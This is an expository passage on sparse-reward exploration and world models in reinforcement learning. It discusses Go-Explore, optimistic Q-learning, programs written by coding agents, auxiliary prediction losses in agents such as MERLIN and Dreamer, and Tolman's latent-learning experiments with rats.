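One way to check the table is to remove a component. Removing the bonus after training would not change how the random network distillation agent plays, because its policy chooses moves from the screens. Removing it before training leaves plain PPO, which scored 2,497 on Montezuma's Revenge and zero on Venture, another hard-exploration game, where the agent with the bonus scored 1,859. Without its archive, Go-Explore would repeatedly take 100 random actions from the start. Mhammedi and Cohan ran such a test on their own method, and exploration failed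 when they stopped using unfamiliarity to choose which copies to continue from.

One version of Go-Explore makes search and policy harder to separate. It returns to places by running a goal-conditioned policy instead of restoring the simulator, and the archive supplies each successive goal. Without the archive, the policy could presumably still get from one place to the next, but it would no longer have the route. But the policy had learned something reusable. Using it to choose actions during exploration led to over four times as many new places as random actions did, partly because it had to learn only once how to get past a particular kind of obstacle.

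If someone moved a key to a different room, a policy that had learned the old route would probably go to the old room. Go-Explore could find the new route, but only by searching again and training the policy on what it found. Sticky actions don't test for this, because they disturb the player's timing but don't change the layout. In Mhammedi and Cohan's robot tasks, the positions of objects or goals changed between episodes, and the policies succeeded at least 95% of the time. But the policies had also trained on changing positions, so they may have learned to respond to what the camera showed.

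The original level already tests foresight. It has six doors and four keys, each of which opens any one door, and the last room lies behind two doors. The player therefore has to save two keys by walking past two doors that are easier to find and would give points immediately. A planner that knew these rules would do this. Burda and colleagues report that their agent finds this strategy only rarely and by chance, and they conclude that coordinating decisions over such long periods is beyond their method.

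Go-Explore passed this test when Ecoffet and colleagues gave it a better description of places, consisting of the level, the room, the player's position and the keys in hand. The archive then treated standing somewhere with two keys as a different place from standing there with none, and the rule for choosing places gave extra weight to the version with the most keys. This system completed all three of the game's levels, and its policies averaged 1,731,645 points, more than the human record of 1.2 million. But people had supplied the insight that keys are worth saving. *TopoExplore* (2026), a later archive method, had a median score of 36,000 against 31,400 for Go-Explore over 200 pairs of runs, and its logs show that most of the gain came from its preference for places with doors and keys.

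### Directed exploration without a model

These systems managed without a model in Atari games. Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, prove a more general result about a simple model-free algorithm. With S states, A actions and H steps in an episode, Q-learning stores an estimated value for each action in each state at each step, or SAH numbers in total. A table of transition probabilities would need S times as many.

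The algorithm starts with high estimates and adds a bonus to every update. Each time the agent takes action a in state x and arrives in x′, the estimate changes to

Q(x, a) ← (1 − αₜ) · Q(x, a) + αₜ · [r + V(x′) + bₜ],

where r is the reward, V(x′) is the estimated value of the next state, and t is the number of times the agent has tried this action in this state. An extended analysis with the same title, *Is Q-Learning Provably Efficient?* (2020), gives the step size as

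αₜ = (H + 1) / (H + t).

The bonus is

bₜ = c · √(H³ · ln(SAT/δ) / t),

where c is a constant, T is the total number of steps and δ is a small allowed probability that the guarantee fails. Four times as many tries halve the bonus.

The bonus keeps the estimates above the true values with high probability, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Either that action is as good as it looks, or trying it lowers the estimate. The bonus also becomes part of V, so it spreads backward through the updates. In a maze, a corridor near the entrance keeps a high value as long as the agent has rarely tried some action far beyond it. The agent will therefore travel a long way to reach an unexplored corner without predicting any of the squares it will cross.

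Jin and colleagues prove that a refined version has a total regret, summed over training, that grows no faster than

√(H³SAT),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Since this grows with the square root of T, the average regret per step shrinks toward zero. With ε-greedy exploration and estimates that start at zero, regret in the worst case grows in proportion to T until T reaches about A^(H/2). For two actions and episodes of 100 steps, that is 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion steps. The two algorithms store the same table of values, so the enormous difference comes from optimism and not from a model.

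A model might still reduce the experience needed. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that a later model-free algorithm, UCB-Advantage, lowers the bound to √(H²SAT), which matches the best possible up to logarithmic factors. But *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that model-based methods achieve the best possible guarantee at every amount of experience, while no known model-free method does.

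The theorem's bound also grows with the number of states, which limits its practical use. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrated hindsight relabelling with a row of fifty bits, for which S is 2⁵⁰ and optimism alone would be hopeless. Pseudo-counts and random network distillation handle large numbers of states by treating similar screens alike, but the theorem doesn't cover these methods. The theorem does show that an agent can seek out distant rewards systematically without a model of what its actions do. The finished policy can be a table of values that the agent looks up.

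### Programs written by coding agents

By 2026, a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, could write the policy itself. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's Codex read an environment's source code and write a program to act in it. They call the code a readable world model because it specifies what every action does. Codex could test and revise its programs, but the finished program had to act alone, using the same observations that the conventional agents received.

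To compare dense and sparse reward, they removed the intermediate rewards from the source code that Codex read. They also trained a conventional agent from scratch on each version of the reward. The table gives the percentage of battles won in StarCraft, a strategy game, and the percentage of successful episodes in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door.

| Task | Conventional agent, dense | Conventional agent, sparse | Written program, dense | Written program, sparse |
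|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3 units against 5 | 69.8 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| StarCraft, 8 identical units against 9 | 94.8 | 0 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| StarCraft, 8 mixed units against 9 | 6.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| StarCraft, corridor | 0 | 0 | 99.3 | 100 |
| Key and door | 11.7 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The conventional agents never succeeded with sparse reward. Most of the written programs did as well as before. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as nearly unchanged, but on one map they fell from 85.3% to 55.7%. The conventional agents used ordinary trial and error, with no exploration bonus or archive, so their failure isn't evidence of what the best exploration methods could do.

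When Zhang and colleagues hid the source code and supplied only a task description and documentation, Codex still wrote programs that succeeded every time on all four grid-world tasks, including the one with the key and door, whose standard reward comes only at the end. Codex could experiment, so it may have worked out some of the rules by playing. But it needed few attempts, and the language model may have read about these grid worlds in pretraining, since they are a public benchmark.

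Access to the code helped more on the harder StarCraft maps and in a walking task. It also changed how one grid-world program explored. In a building with four rooms, the code showed that each inner wall has a single opening. The program used this rule to fill in walls it had not yet seen and reached the goal in 28.4 moves on average, compared with 34.4 for programs written without the code.

That program keeps a map and reasons from it, but others are closer to reflexes. In one StarCraft program, a unit retreats when the nearest enemy of a certain type comes within 2.8 map units. Codex had to consider what would happen in a battle to choose such a rule, but the unit only has to follow it. This resembles background planning, because a language model does the planning before the program acts.

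Zhang and colleagues also changed the levels. A program written for an eight-by-eight grid with moving obstacles succeeded every time there, but only 15% and 19% of the time on two smaller grids with random starting positions. Codex then read the code for the new grids and revised the program once, without playing. The success rate rose to 100% on both. So for these tasks, the ability to adapt to a new level was in the coding agent. But a revision for a much larger StarCraft battle, 27 units against 30, never won.

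None of these tasks is as hard to explore as Montezuma's Revenge, where coding agents have done much less well. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes how an earlier version of Codex wrote programs for all 57 Atari games without reading their source code. The median result was comparable with PPO's after about ten million steps. But on Montezuma's Revenge, the best program Weng describes scored 400 points by playing back a fixed list of 86 compound actions from one starting point, with sticky actions turned off. An earlier attempt, which searched a graph of game states, got closer to the key but never scored. Weng concludes that such games need programs that can search, recover from failure and remember for a long time. The 400-point program resembles a memorised code for a combination lock, since it earns a rare reward without checking what its actions do.

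*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the planner running during play. One language model studies recorded moves from Montezuma's Revenge and writes a program that simulates the game. A second model then plays, and before each decision it receives the simulated result of holding each possible action for eight frames. For the actions the second model chose, the simulation predicted the character's exact position 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an earlier method, PoE-World, in the same test. The second model reached five of eight subgoals.

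This system has an explicit world model and consults it before acting, but it learned neither the model nor the planning from the game's reward. The language models' weights never changed. Dong and colleagues chose the subgoals and the planning procedure, and they supplied a description of the game that included the coordinates of the walls. When the player died or got stuck, the system restored the last checkpoint, much as Go-Explore returns to a place in its archive. In *Code to Control* (2026), by contrast, a language model writes controllers for six Atari games that act without consulting a world model at every step. The controllers outscored an agent trained with PPO for 100,000 steps on all six games.

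In these systems, the knowledge and the habit of reasoning ahead came with the language model, not from the game's reward. This doesn't quite rule out sparse reward as their source, because developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on problems where only the final result counts. Weng describes coding agents as products of such training. That training may well have strengthened their planning, but studies that begin with a finished language model can't separate its effect from that of pretraining.

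Further training on task reward can also leave a language model poor at exploring. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives the example of a model trained only to complete household tasks. The model was given 50 steps to explore a simulated bedroom, with no task to complete. It stopped after one step without touching anything, then wrote that it needed to explore the room.

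## Prediction losses as the source of world models

Many agents that succeed in sparse-reward tasks have world models. Under the source premise, the sparse reward selected for these models, but designers usually trained the agents to predict something as well. To investigate which signal was responsible, researchers can remove the prediction loss, or prevent reward from changing the model, and compare the resulting agents.

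### Counting the training targets

Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and gives a single reward of 1. At each step the agent sees a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, a common format in Atari experiments. A network that predicts the next image has 7,056 numbers to match per step, or about 7 million over the episode, while the reward supplies only one nonzero number.

These counts exaggerate the difference. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike and most of the picture stays the same between steps, so the 7 million targets contain much less information than 7 million independent values would. A value function can also turn the single reward into 1,000 targets, because each step has its own discounted return. But all of those targets come from one reward, which carries at most one bit if it shows only whether the episode succeeded. If one episode in a hundred succeeds, it carries about 0.08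 bits on average.

An episode without reward leaves the policy unchanged under REINFORCE, but it still provides all the pixel targets for a prediction loss. A network trained on that loss can therefore learn what actions lead to before the agent has ever succeeded.

### Extra tasks for agents in mazes

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, added three tasks to an ordinary recurrent agent and called the result UNREAL:

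- Pixel control: the network learns which actions would most change each cell of a 20-by-20 grid laid over the image.
- Reward prediction: from three recent frames, the network predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of the examples come from rewarded moments, however rare these are.
- Value replay: the value function gets extra training on stored experience.

The first task alone supplies 400 artificial rewards per step. The policies for changing pixels never control the agent, but they share most of their layers with the policy that does.

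On 13 three-dimensional levels, the extra tasks raised the mean score from 54% to 87% of an expert human's, and the median from 45% to 92%. UNREAL matched the basic agent's best score in about a tenth of the steps. These results are good evidence that denser training signals help, but weak evidence about world models, because Jaderberg and colleagues measured performance without testing for a model inside the network. Moreover, two of the three extra tasks concern reward, and the third trains the network to control the image more than to predict it.

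Jaderberg and colleagues compared pixel control with more conventional prediction on three maze levels. Learning to control pixel changes worked best, followed by predicting the next change. Reconstructing the current image sped up early learning but left the final score below that of the agent with no extra task. They suggest that reconstruction made the network focus on irrelevant scenery, because rewarding objects were rarely in view.

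*Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) used tasks closer to mapping. The agent had to estimate how far away things were from a colour image, and in some versions also to report whether it had returned to an earlier location. The table gives the area under the learning curve, which is larger for agents that learn faster or score higher. In the random-goal mazes, the goal moves between episodes.

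| Maze | No extra task | Reward prediction | Depth prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-shaped | 143.3 | 128.2 | 203.5 |
| Large, fixed goal | 59.9 | 100.6 | 157.6 |
| Small, random goal | 45.5 | 54.4 | 71.1 |
| Large, random goal | 37.0 | 68.3 | 82.1 |

The last column isn't directly comparable with the first two, because the agent that predicted depth trained on the full rewards. The agents in the first two columns trained on clipped rewards, which made an apple worth as much as the goal. Without clipping, the basic agent's training was unstable. Training the depth-predicting agent to also recognise places it had visited brought no further gain in most mazes.

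Depth prediction also seemed to help the agent represent its position. In the small maze with a random goal, a linear probe picked out the agent's location from 50 possibilities with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 51.1% for a simpler recurrent agent. That agent also lacked a second memory layer and information about its own speed, so depth prediction may not account for the whole difference. In the I-shaped maze, however, the probe was 87.8% accurate for the simpler agent and only 62.3% for the depth-predicting agent, even though the depth-predicting agent scored higher. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the symmetry of this maze lets an agent use the same policy in opposite arms without tracking its exact location.

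Neither extra task requires the network to predict the result of an action. The benefit may therefore come from better perception and memory, which a planner would need but a purely reactive agent could also use.

### MERLIN's memory

A stronger test separates the part of the agent that learns to predict from the part that learns to act. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) does this with an agent called MERLIN. Its predictor compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and stores the list in an external memory. Before each new observation, the predictor uses the memory and past actions to forecast the next list. Training penalises errors in the forecast and in reconstructing the observation. The policy can read the memory, but the gradients that train the policy on reward do not reach the predictor.

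Wayne and colleagues compared MERLIN with two agents trained on reward alone, one with ordinary recurrent memory and one with an external memory like MERLIN's. The agents had 90 seconds to find a goal in an unfamiliar building and then return to it as often as possible from random starting points. In the standard buildings, MERLIN reached the goal 40 times on average, while each of the other agents reached it 24 times. In larger buildings, MERLIN reached it 24 times and the others 11 times. MERLIN also learned to play a card game of finding matching pairs optimally, while the other two agents failed to solve it.

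MERLIN also stored information before it became useful. In one task, the agent first collected apples in a T-shaped maze with a different object in each arm. After a detour down a long corridor, it returned to the maze, where the arms were now closed and one of the two objects was displayed in a glass case. It could open one door and earned 10 points for choosing the arm with the matching object. MERLIN learned to choose correctly, while the reward-only agents did no better than chance.

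The reward-only agents were at a technical disadvantage because their training could connect a decision only to events in the previous 1.3 seconds. Making this window ten times longer helped the agent with external memory on some tasks, but it still did worse than MERLIN, even after much more training. In the card game, the window already covered the whole episode. The short window therefore can't fully explain why the reward-only agents did worse.

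MERLIN is one of the clearest cases of prediction producing a useful model where reward alone did not, but reward still influenced the model because the predictor also had to estimate the future return. Performance fell badly when Wayne and colleagues removed this requirement, and it also fell when they removed all the others. When they varied the weight on predicting the return, the agent that predicted images best was not the one that performed best. The predictor needed the observations to learn about the buildings, but it also needed the return to learn which parts of them mattered.

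It is not clear that MERLIN planned, either. Its policy never ran the predictor forward to predict where an action would lead. One of its memory-reading mechanisms concentrated on doorways along the route to the goal, which Wayne and colleagues interpret as a sign of hierarchical behaviour, but a policy can retrieve a useful landmark without comparing alternative routes.

### Prediction error as a reward

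A prediction loss can help in a completely different way if the algorithm also uses the error as a novelty bonus. Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, trained a network to predict its own representations of future observations. The network reads the history so far, then receives only the agent's next actions and predicts up to eight steps ahead in Atari games. For a prediction p and the representation q that a slowly updated copy of the network later computes, the loss is

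‖ p/‖p‖ − q/‖q‖ ‖²,

which is zero when the two point in the same direction. The agent receives a bonus for reaching observations that the network predicted badly.

The loss therefore leads the agent to explore unfamiliar places and also trains layers that the policy also uses. Guo and colleagues partly separated these effects by giving the policy its own network, so that prediction could influence the policy only through the bonus. The overall score in the table is the average percentage of human performance across ten hard-exploration Atari games, with each game capped at 100%.

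| Use of prediction | Overall score | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 160 | 0 |
| Bonus only | 80.8 | 9,091 | 0 |
| Bonus and shared layers | 93.6 | 13,518 | 25,176 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, most of the improvement came from the exploration bonus. On Pitfall, the bonus did not help unless the policy also shared the predictor's layers. These results are averages over only three training runs. The experiment also had no version with shared layers and no bonus, so it does not show what prediction would have contributed without the change in exploration.

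The method also did well on eight three-dimensional tasks, where an agent might have to use one object to get at another before it received any reward. A single agent trained on all eight performed strongly on five, while ordinary reinforcement learning failed. Predicting one step ahead worked about as well overall as predicting eight in Atari, but led to much slower learning in the three-dimensional tasks, where the agent saw only what was in front of it. Guo and colleagues did not test separate networks on these tasks because of the memory required.

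Prediction can help even a policy that shares nothing with the predictor. In *Predictive Coding for Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards* (Lu, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2019), a network first learned to predict later states by training on random wandering in a maze. It learned to represent two squares on opposite sides of a wall as far apart when the walk between them was long. The researchers then grouped squares with similar representations and gave the agent an extra reward for entering the goal's group. The success rate rose from 61% to 98% in a maze with a U-shaped barrier and from 71% to 98% in one with four rooms. The policy still received the raw state, so what the predictor had learned about the maze's layout affected it only through the extra reward.

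### What trains Dreamer's model

Dreamer is a family of agents with explicit world models. Its third version, DreamerV3, learns a compact internal state, predicts how that state changes with each action, and trains a policy on imagined sequences of states. This is background planning, because the policy acts without searching through possible futures.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AirDreamer*, use the method to fly a drone around obstacles, and write the world model's loss as

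L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep.

L_pred penalises errors in reconstructing the observation and in predicting the reward and whether the episode continues. L_dyn moves the model's forecast of the state toward the state it infers after receiving the observation. L_rep moves the inferred state toward the forecast, which makes inferred states easier to predict. Reward is only one of the 3,857 quantities that the model has to match at each step. The others are the 3,840 pixels of the drone's depth image, 15 numbers from its other sensors, and whether the episode continues.

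Liu and colleagues argue that the world model makes sparse reward practical, because the policy can learn from a rare success through many imagined flights. But their reward is only partly sparse. The drone earns 100 points for reaching the goal and 10 for every metre it gets closer, so 10 metres of progress are worth as much as arriving. Smaller terms cover altitude and keeping clear of obstacles.

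Danijar Hafner and colleagues tested which part of DreamerV3's loss matters by blocking gradients. In one version, they stopped reconstruction from changing the model's internal state, and in another, they stopped reward and value prediction from changing it. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. This is direct evidence against sparse reward as the source of the world model, since observations did more than reward to shape the representation that the policy relied on.

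The same paper, published in *Nature* in 2025, reports that DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. This takes a long series of steps, from gathering wood to making an iron pickaxe, and the agent received a reward for each of twelve milestones, the last of which was the diamond. Few of its actions earned a reward, but the designers had divided the task into much shorter ones.

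Dreamer 4, which Hafner and two colleagues introduced later in 2025, separates the two signals further. Its world model learned first from recordings of human play, and the policy then practised only inside that model. In the game itself, the agent collected diamonds in a small share of its attempts. Most of its knowledge of Minecraft therefore came from predicting recordings. But the people in those recordings were pursuing goals, so the data contained useful behaviour that random exploration would rarely produce.

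A reconstruction loss doesn't guarantee success when reward is sparse. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports that DreamerV3 learned a suboptimal policy in Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and that a novelty bonus lowered its returns further. The same bonus may have helped in Crafter, a more complex survival game.

Even when such an agent succeeds, its model may be inaccurate. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) gave models a starting observation and a series of actions. They then used R² to compare the internal state each model predicted with the one it inferred from what actually happened, with 100% meaning perfect agreement. On CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to swing a pole upright, DreamerV3 scored 95% after ten steps when it received the exact position and speed of each part,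 but 64% when it received only images. TD-MPC2, another agent with a learned model, scored 97% and 30%, though both agents could still solve the task from images.

TD-MPC2 normally plans with its model, so it is surprising that such poor predictions were good enough. To find out why, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts trained to predict reward, value and good actions, and planned with the remaining model alone. Performance dropped sharply on the image versions of CartPole and a pendulum task. The removed parts had evidently compensated for the model's errors. High reward is therefore weak evidence of an accurate world model, even in an agent designed to have one.

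### MuZero and models trained on reward

MuZero is a game-playing system that searches using a learned model. For each step in a series of actions, the model predicts the reward, the value of the resulting state and the moves that the search would favour. Training adjusts the internal state only to improve these predictions, so the model doesn't have to predict observations. MuZero is the best-known case of a world model whose training signal comes from reward, both directly and through the value estimates and the search.

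Such a model can leave out anything that makes no difference to the agent's decisions. Christopher Grimm and colleagues formalised this idea in 2020 as value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if both give the same average of

r + γV(s′)

for every state, policy and value function V in the set. Here r is the next reward, s′ the next state and γ the discount. A model of a maze could merge all dead ends with equal value into one state and still pass this test. It would be useless for drawing a map, but it might be enough for reaching the exit.

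The definition also shows why sparse rewards provide little training signal for such a model. Before the agent's first success, every observed reward is zero, and a value function trained on those rewards should also be zero everywhere. Any model that always predicts zero reward then fits the data perfectly, whatever it implies about how actions change the world. In a maze, it could represent every square as the same state. A model that has to predict images or positions can't do this, because those differ from square to square.

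MuZero's results fit this account. It set records for average performance across the Atari games but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, according to its developers' 2020 paper in *Nature*. The failure shows that an agent with a learned model and a search procedure still has to encounter the reward. It doesn't prove that this kind of model is unsuitable for hard-exploration tasks, because MuZero had no special method for exploring. Where rewards were frequent, reward-based training produced models good enough to support strong planning, but the developers had designed the network as a model and supplied the search.

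### Keeping task reward out of the model

The most direct test of the premise that prediction losses are the source of world models is to train a world model without task reward and then see whether it helps with the task. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) did this, combining 24 intrinsic objectives, which reward exploration, with three ways of training Dreamer's representations. One reconstructs the observation, another predicts the representation of the next observation, and the third matches the internal state to a representation of the current observation.

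During exploration, a separate network could learn to predict task reward, and a separate policy could practise the task inside the world model. But gradients from task reward did not reach the world model or the exploring policy. Gradients from the intrinsic rewards did not reach the world model either, so these rewards could influence it only by changing which experiences it learned from.

In simulated robot-control tasks where agents received their joint positions, many of these agents did as well as one trained on the task from the start. Results were weaker in Craftax, a survival game where the agent must gather materials and make tools. After five million steps of exploration, and before the agent had played with the task as its goal, the best combination reached 51% of the score of the agent trained on the task.

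Keller and colleagues then let the agents practise Craftax for 500,000 steps, with task reward now updating the model. They kept the model and stored experience from exploration but replaced the task policy with an untrained one. The best agent scored 15.8. An agent trained from scratch scored 5.9 after the same number of steps and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to match it. The benefit must have come from the model and the stored experience, because no task policy carried over.

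These results show that an agent can acquire a useful world model without any influence from task reward, but that the prediction loss is not enough by itself. In Craftax, many of the objectives that rewarded broad coverage or distinctive skills produced models no better than those from random exploration, even with the same training losses. Curiosity-based objectives worked best, particularly with reconstruction. Keller and colleagues caution that the three representation methods differed in more than their losses, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reconstruction.

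Practising inside the model also helped the agents only up to a point. In Craftax, training the policy inside the model for 50,000 updates instead of 5,000 improved its initial score but made it adapt worse once it played the real game. Training for 500,000 updates did not improve the initial score further and made adaptation much worse. The researchers suggest that the model was accurate about familiar situations but not about the steps needed for further progress, and that extra practice committed the policy to what the model already covered.

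In December 2025, Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues reported in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* that prediction can produce something closer to the parts of a plan. They started with networks trained to predict sequences of behaviour in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. A second network learned to steer the first by changing its activations. Each setting it learned produced a meaningful series of actions, such as going to a particular subgoal, and it also learned when to switch to the next setting.

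The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to the choice of setting instead of to each individual action. This worked on sparse-reward tasks where ordinary reinforcement learning on the same pretrained network failed, probably because a task that takes many actions may need only a few subgoals. With ten options at each choice, a random agent has one chance in a thousand of picking three correct subgoals in a row, but one in 10³⁰ of picking thirty correct actions.

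Here sequence prediction came first and made the sparse reward learnable, which is the reverse of the order in the argument from sparse reward. But as with Dreamer 4, the sequences came from agents that were already acting toward goals. The model learned the subgoals by predicting these agents' behaviour, and would presumably have learned fewer from random movements.

### What reward adds

Prediction losses train a network on everything they cover, whether or not it matters for the task. In the UNREAL experiments, reconstruction lowered final scores, and MERLIN did badly when predicting the return had too little weight. The problem should be worst when the important object is small, since a network can reconstruct nearly every pixel of a room correctly and still miss the key the agent needs. A reward signal corrects this once the agent has earned some reward, because the reward depends on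 the key however few pixels it covers.

In Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's experiments, a model called LeWM predicted well but performed poorly on the image version of CartPole. They trained it only to predict its own future representations, without any reward, and then used it for planning. It scored 97% for consistency after ten steps, far higher than TD-MPC2, but earned only 151 points, compared with 757 when it received exact positions and speeds. Swinging the pole up takes much longer than ten steps, so accurate short predictions were not enough to plan the whole movement.

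Reward also affects what experience the model is trained to predict. A model can learn how doors work only if the agent opens some, and an agent that pursues reward may reach parts of a game that a random one never sees. Sparse reward could therefore be partly responsible for a world model even if no gradient from it ever reached the model. This influence would still be weaker than the source premise requires, because reward would affect only which experience the agent collects, and the model would learn from that experience through the prediction loss.

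Prediction losses are not necessary for a world model, since reward alone sometimes produces one, as it did in the Sokoban agents and the blind navigation agents. But those agents received frequent rewards, so their results don't show that sparse reward can do the same.

### Effects that the ablations cannot separate

Removing a prediction loss usually also changes the data an agent learns from. An agent that learns faster reaches new places sooner, and the better data it collects there improve its representations further. When MERLIN outperforms a reward-only agent, part of the difference may come from this feedback and not directly from the loss. Researchers could control for it by training both networks on the same recorded episodes, although neither would then benefit from its own exploration.

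The experiments also do not clearly show whether reward cannot produce a world model or would produce one only slowly. UNREAL learned about ten times as fast as the basic agent, but on some levels its advantage might have shrunk with longer training. The reward-only agents in the MERLIN experiments improved on some tasks with longer training and a longer window for assigning credit. Their failure on the card game is stronger evidence that reward cannot produce a world model, but it comes from particular networks and training budgets.

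Most of these studies measure scores, and a higher score could reflect better vision, memory or exploration rather than a better model of what actions do. None of them varies reward density and the prediction loss independently and then tests the model inside each agent. If prediction losses are the main source of world models, agents trained with such a loss on the same experience should have about equally good models whether reward is dense or sparse. If sparse reward selects for world models, agents trained on sparse reward should have better models than agents trained on dense reward, even without a prediction loss.

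## Latent learning and cognitive maps in animals

Keller and colleagues found that an agent could acquire a useful world model without any influence from task reward. Psychologists reached a similar result almost a century ago by letting hungry rats run through a maze for days before putting any food in it. If a rat needs food to learn the layout of a maze, one that has never found food there should know little more about it than a rat new to the maze.

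### Food on the eleventh day

Hugh Blodgett published the first of these experiments in 1929. Hungry rats ran once a day through a maze with six choice points, each with a blind alley and a way forward. One group found food at the end of every run. A second group found none until the seventh day, and a third none until the third day. On days without food in the maze, these two groups ate later in their home cages. They kept making many errors until their first meal in the maze, and then their errors fell steeply. Blodgett called this latent learning. Philip Jensen explains in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957) that the term originally meant any learning that doesn't show in performance.

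Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran the best-known latent learning experiment in 1930, using rats in a maze of fourteen units. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found it only from day 11 onward. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* charts the results over 22 days. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12, after a single meal in the maze, the third group performed as well as the rats that had found food every day. Ormrod (2008) notes that the third group overtook those rats.

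This change is too sudden for the rats to have learned the route from the food. After one meal, a learner using one-step value updates would have changed its estimate only for the last choice in the maze. An eligibility trace could carry credit back to the first choice, but it would also credit the blind alleys the rat had entered on that run. Tolman concluded that the rats already knew the layout and that the food gave them a reason to use it.

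### Explanations without a map

Tolman's opponents held stimulus-response theories, in which learning strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes their favourite analogy, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing actions. In Clark Hull's version, only reward strengthens a connection, so Hull's followers had to explain how rats could learn without food.

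The rats may have been rewarded after all, because the experimenter took each one out of the maze when it reached the end, and a rat may well prefer its home cage to a strange maze. Another type of experiment avoids this problem. Jensen let rats explore a six-unit maze for three hours on each of two days, put them in at different points and took them out from wherever they were, so being taken out couldn't favour the route to where food would later appear. Once there was food, these rats still did better than rats that had spent the same time in a smaller maze. But both groups had earlier found food in the smaller maze, so the rats in the larger one may have explored it in the hope of finding more.

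Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale proposed that the rats had learned weak habits before the food arrived, and that the tendency to make a response is the strength of the habit multiplied by the animal's drive. If the habit strengths are 0.5 for the correct path and 0.4 for a blind alley, raising the drive from 1 to 4 widens the gap between the two tendencies from 0.1 to 0.4. Finding food would raise the drive the next time the rat entered the maze, and its errors would suddenly fall. This explanation works only if the rats had begun to prefer the correct path before they found food. Ormrod points to some evidence that they had, which is that both unfed groups in Tolman and Honzik's experiment improved a little.

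A third explanation is that rats get tired of blind alleys and start to avoid them. Jensen tested this by closing the blind alleys during exploration, leaving only the correct path. When Jensen reopened the alleys and put food in the maze, these rats did no better than the controls. Rats that had explored a version with no blind alleys and no single correct path also did no better than controls. Jensen concluded that the earlier advantage came mostly from avoiding blind alleys, not from a map. But the first test involved only 21 rats, and newly opened alleys might attract a curious rat even if it knew the way. In the second test, knowing the layout may have saved little effort because many routes led to the food.

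Donald Thistlethwaite reviewed this literature in 1951 and sorted it into four types of experiment. In two, the maze contains no food at first, and the rats either make set runs or explore freely. In the other two, the maze contains food or water that the rat doesn't need at the time, such as when a thirsty rat runs a maze containing only food. Jensen reports fairly consistent evidence of latent learning from the first two types and highly contradictory results from the others. Rats may therefore learn where passages lead more reliably than they learn where to find things they don't currently want.

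Textbooks often leave out these difficulties. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, examined 48 introductory textbooks and criticised the claim that the experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. The criticism is fair, since withholding food doesn't remove every possible reward. But none of the three alternative explanations makes food the cause of the earlier learning. The rats had acquired a map, weak habits or a dislike of blind alleys before they found food at the end of the maze.

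### The sunburst maze

Blocking a rat's usual path can test whether it has learned a map, which might let it work out another way, or only a chain of habits, which should leave it lost. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, trained 56 rats to cross a round table and follow a path with several right-angled turns to food. After each rat had made five full runs, they blocked the path and attached 18 new ones radiating from the table. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36%) ran to the end of the one that pointed most directly at the food's old location. Random choice among the twelve paths that the experimenters counted would have given about 8%. Tolman used this result as evidence when he introduced the term "cognitive map" in 1948, as Kim recounts in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (2022).

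An obvious weakness of the experiment was that the only light in the room was a lamp just behind the food, so the rats could have headed for the lamp. Tolman and colleagues replied that a rat on the direct path saw the lamp at an angle of 50 degrees, not head-on as in training, and that the neighbouring paths offered similar views but attracted only five rats between them. Later experiments mostly support them on this point. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 sunburst experiments and found an above-chance preference for paths leading toward a light in only 6%, all with human participants.

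The larger problem is that few later experiments found the shortcut effect. Duvelle and Grieves report an above-chance preference for the shortcut in only 17% of the experiments, including the original. In 32%, the subjects preferred a path next to the blocked one, and in 26% they had no clear preference. The table gives some of the results that Kim compares, including those from *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (Wilson and Wilson, 2018), which tested people in a virtual version of the experiment.

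| Experiment | Chose the most direct path | Chose a path next to the blocked one |
|---|---|---|
| Tolman and colleagues, 53 rats | 36% | 9% |
| Gentry, Brown and Kaplan, nearly the same maze | 0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with nine more training runs | 0% | 30% |
| Gentry, Brown and Lee, 80 rats in a longer maze | 5% | 52.5% |
| Wilson and Wilson, 20 people, even lighting | 5% | 35% |

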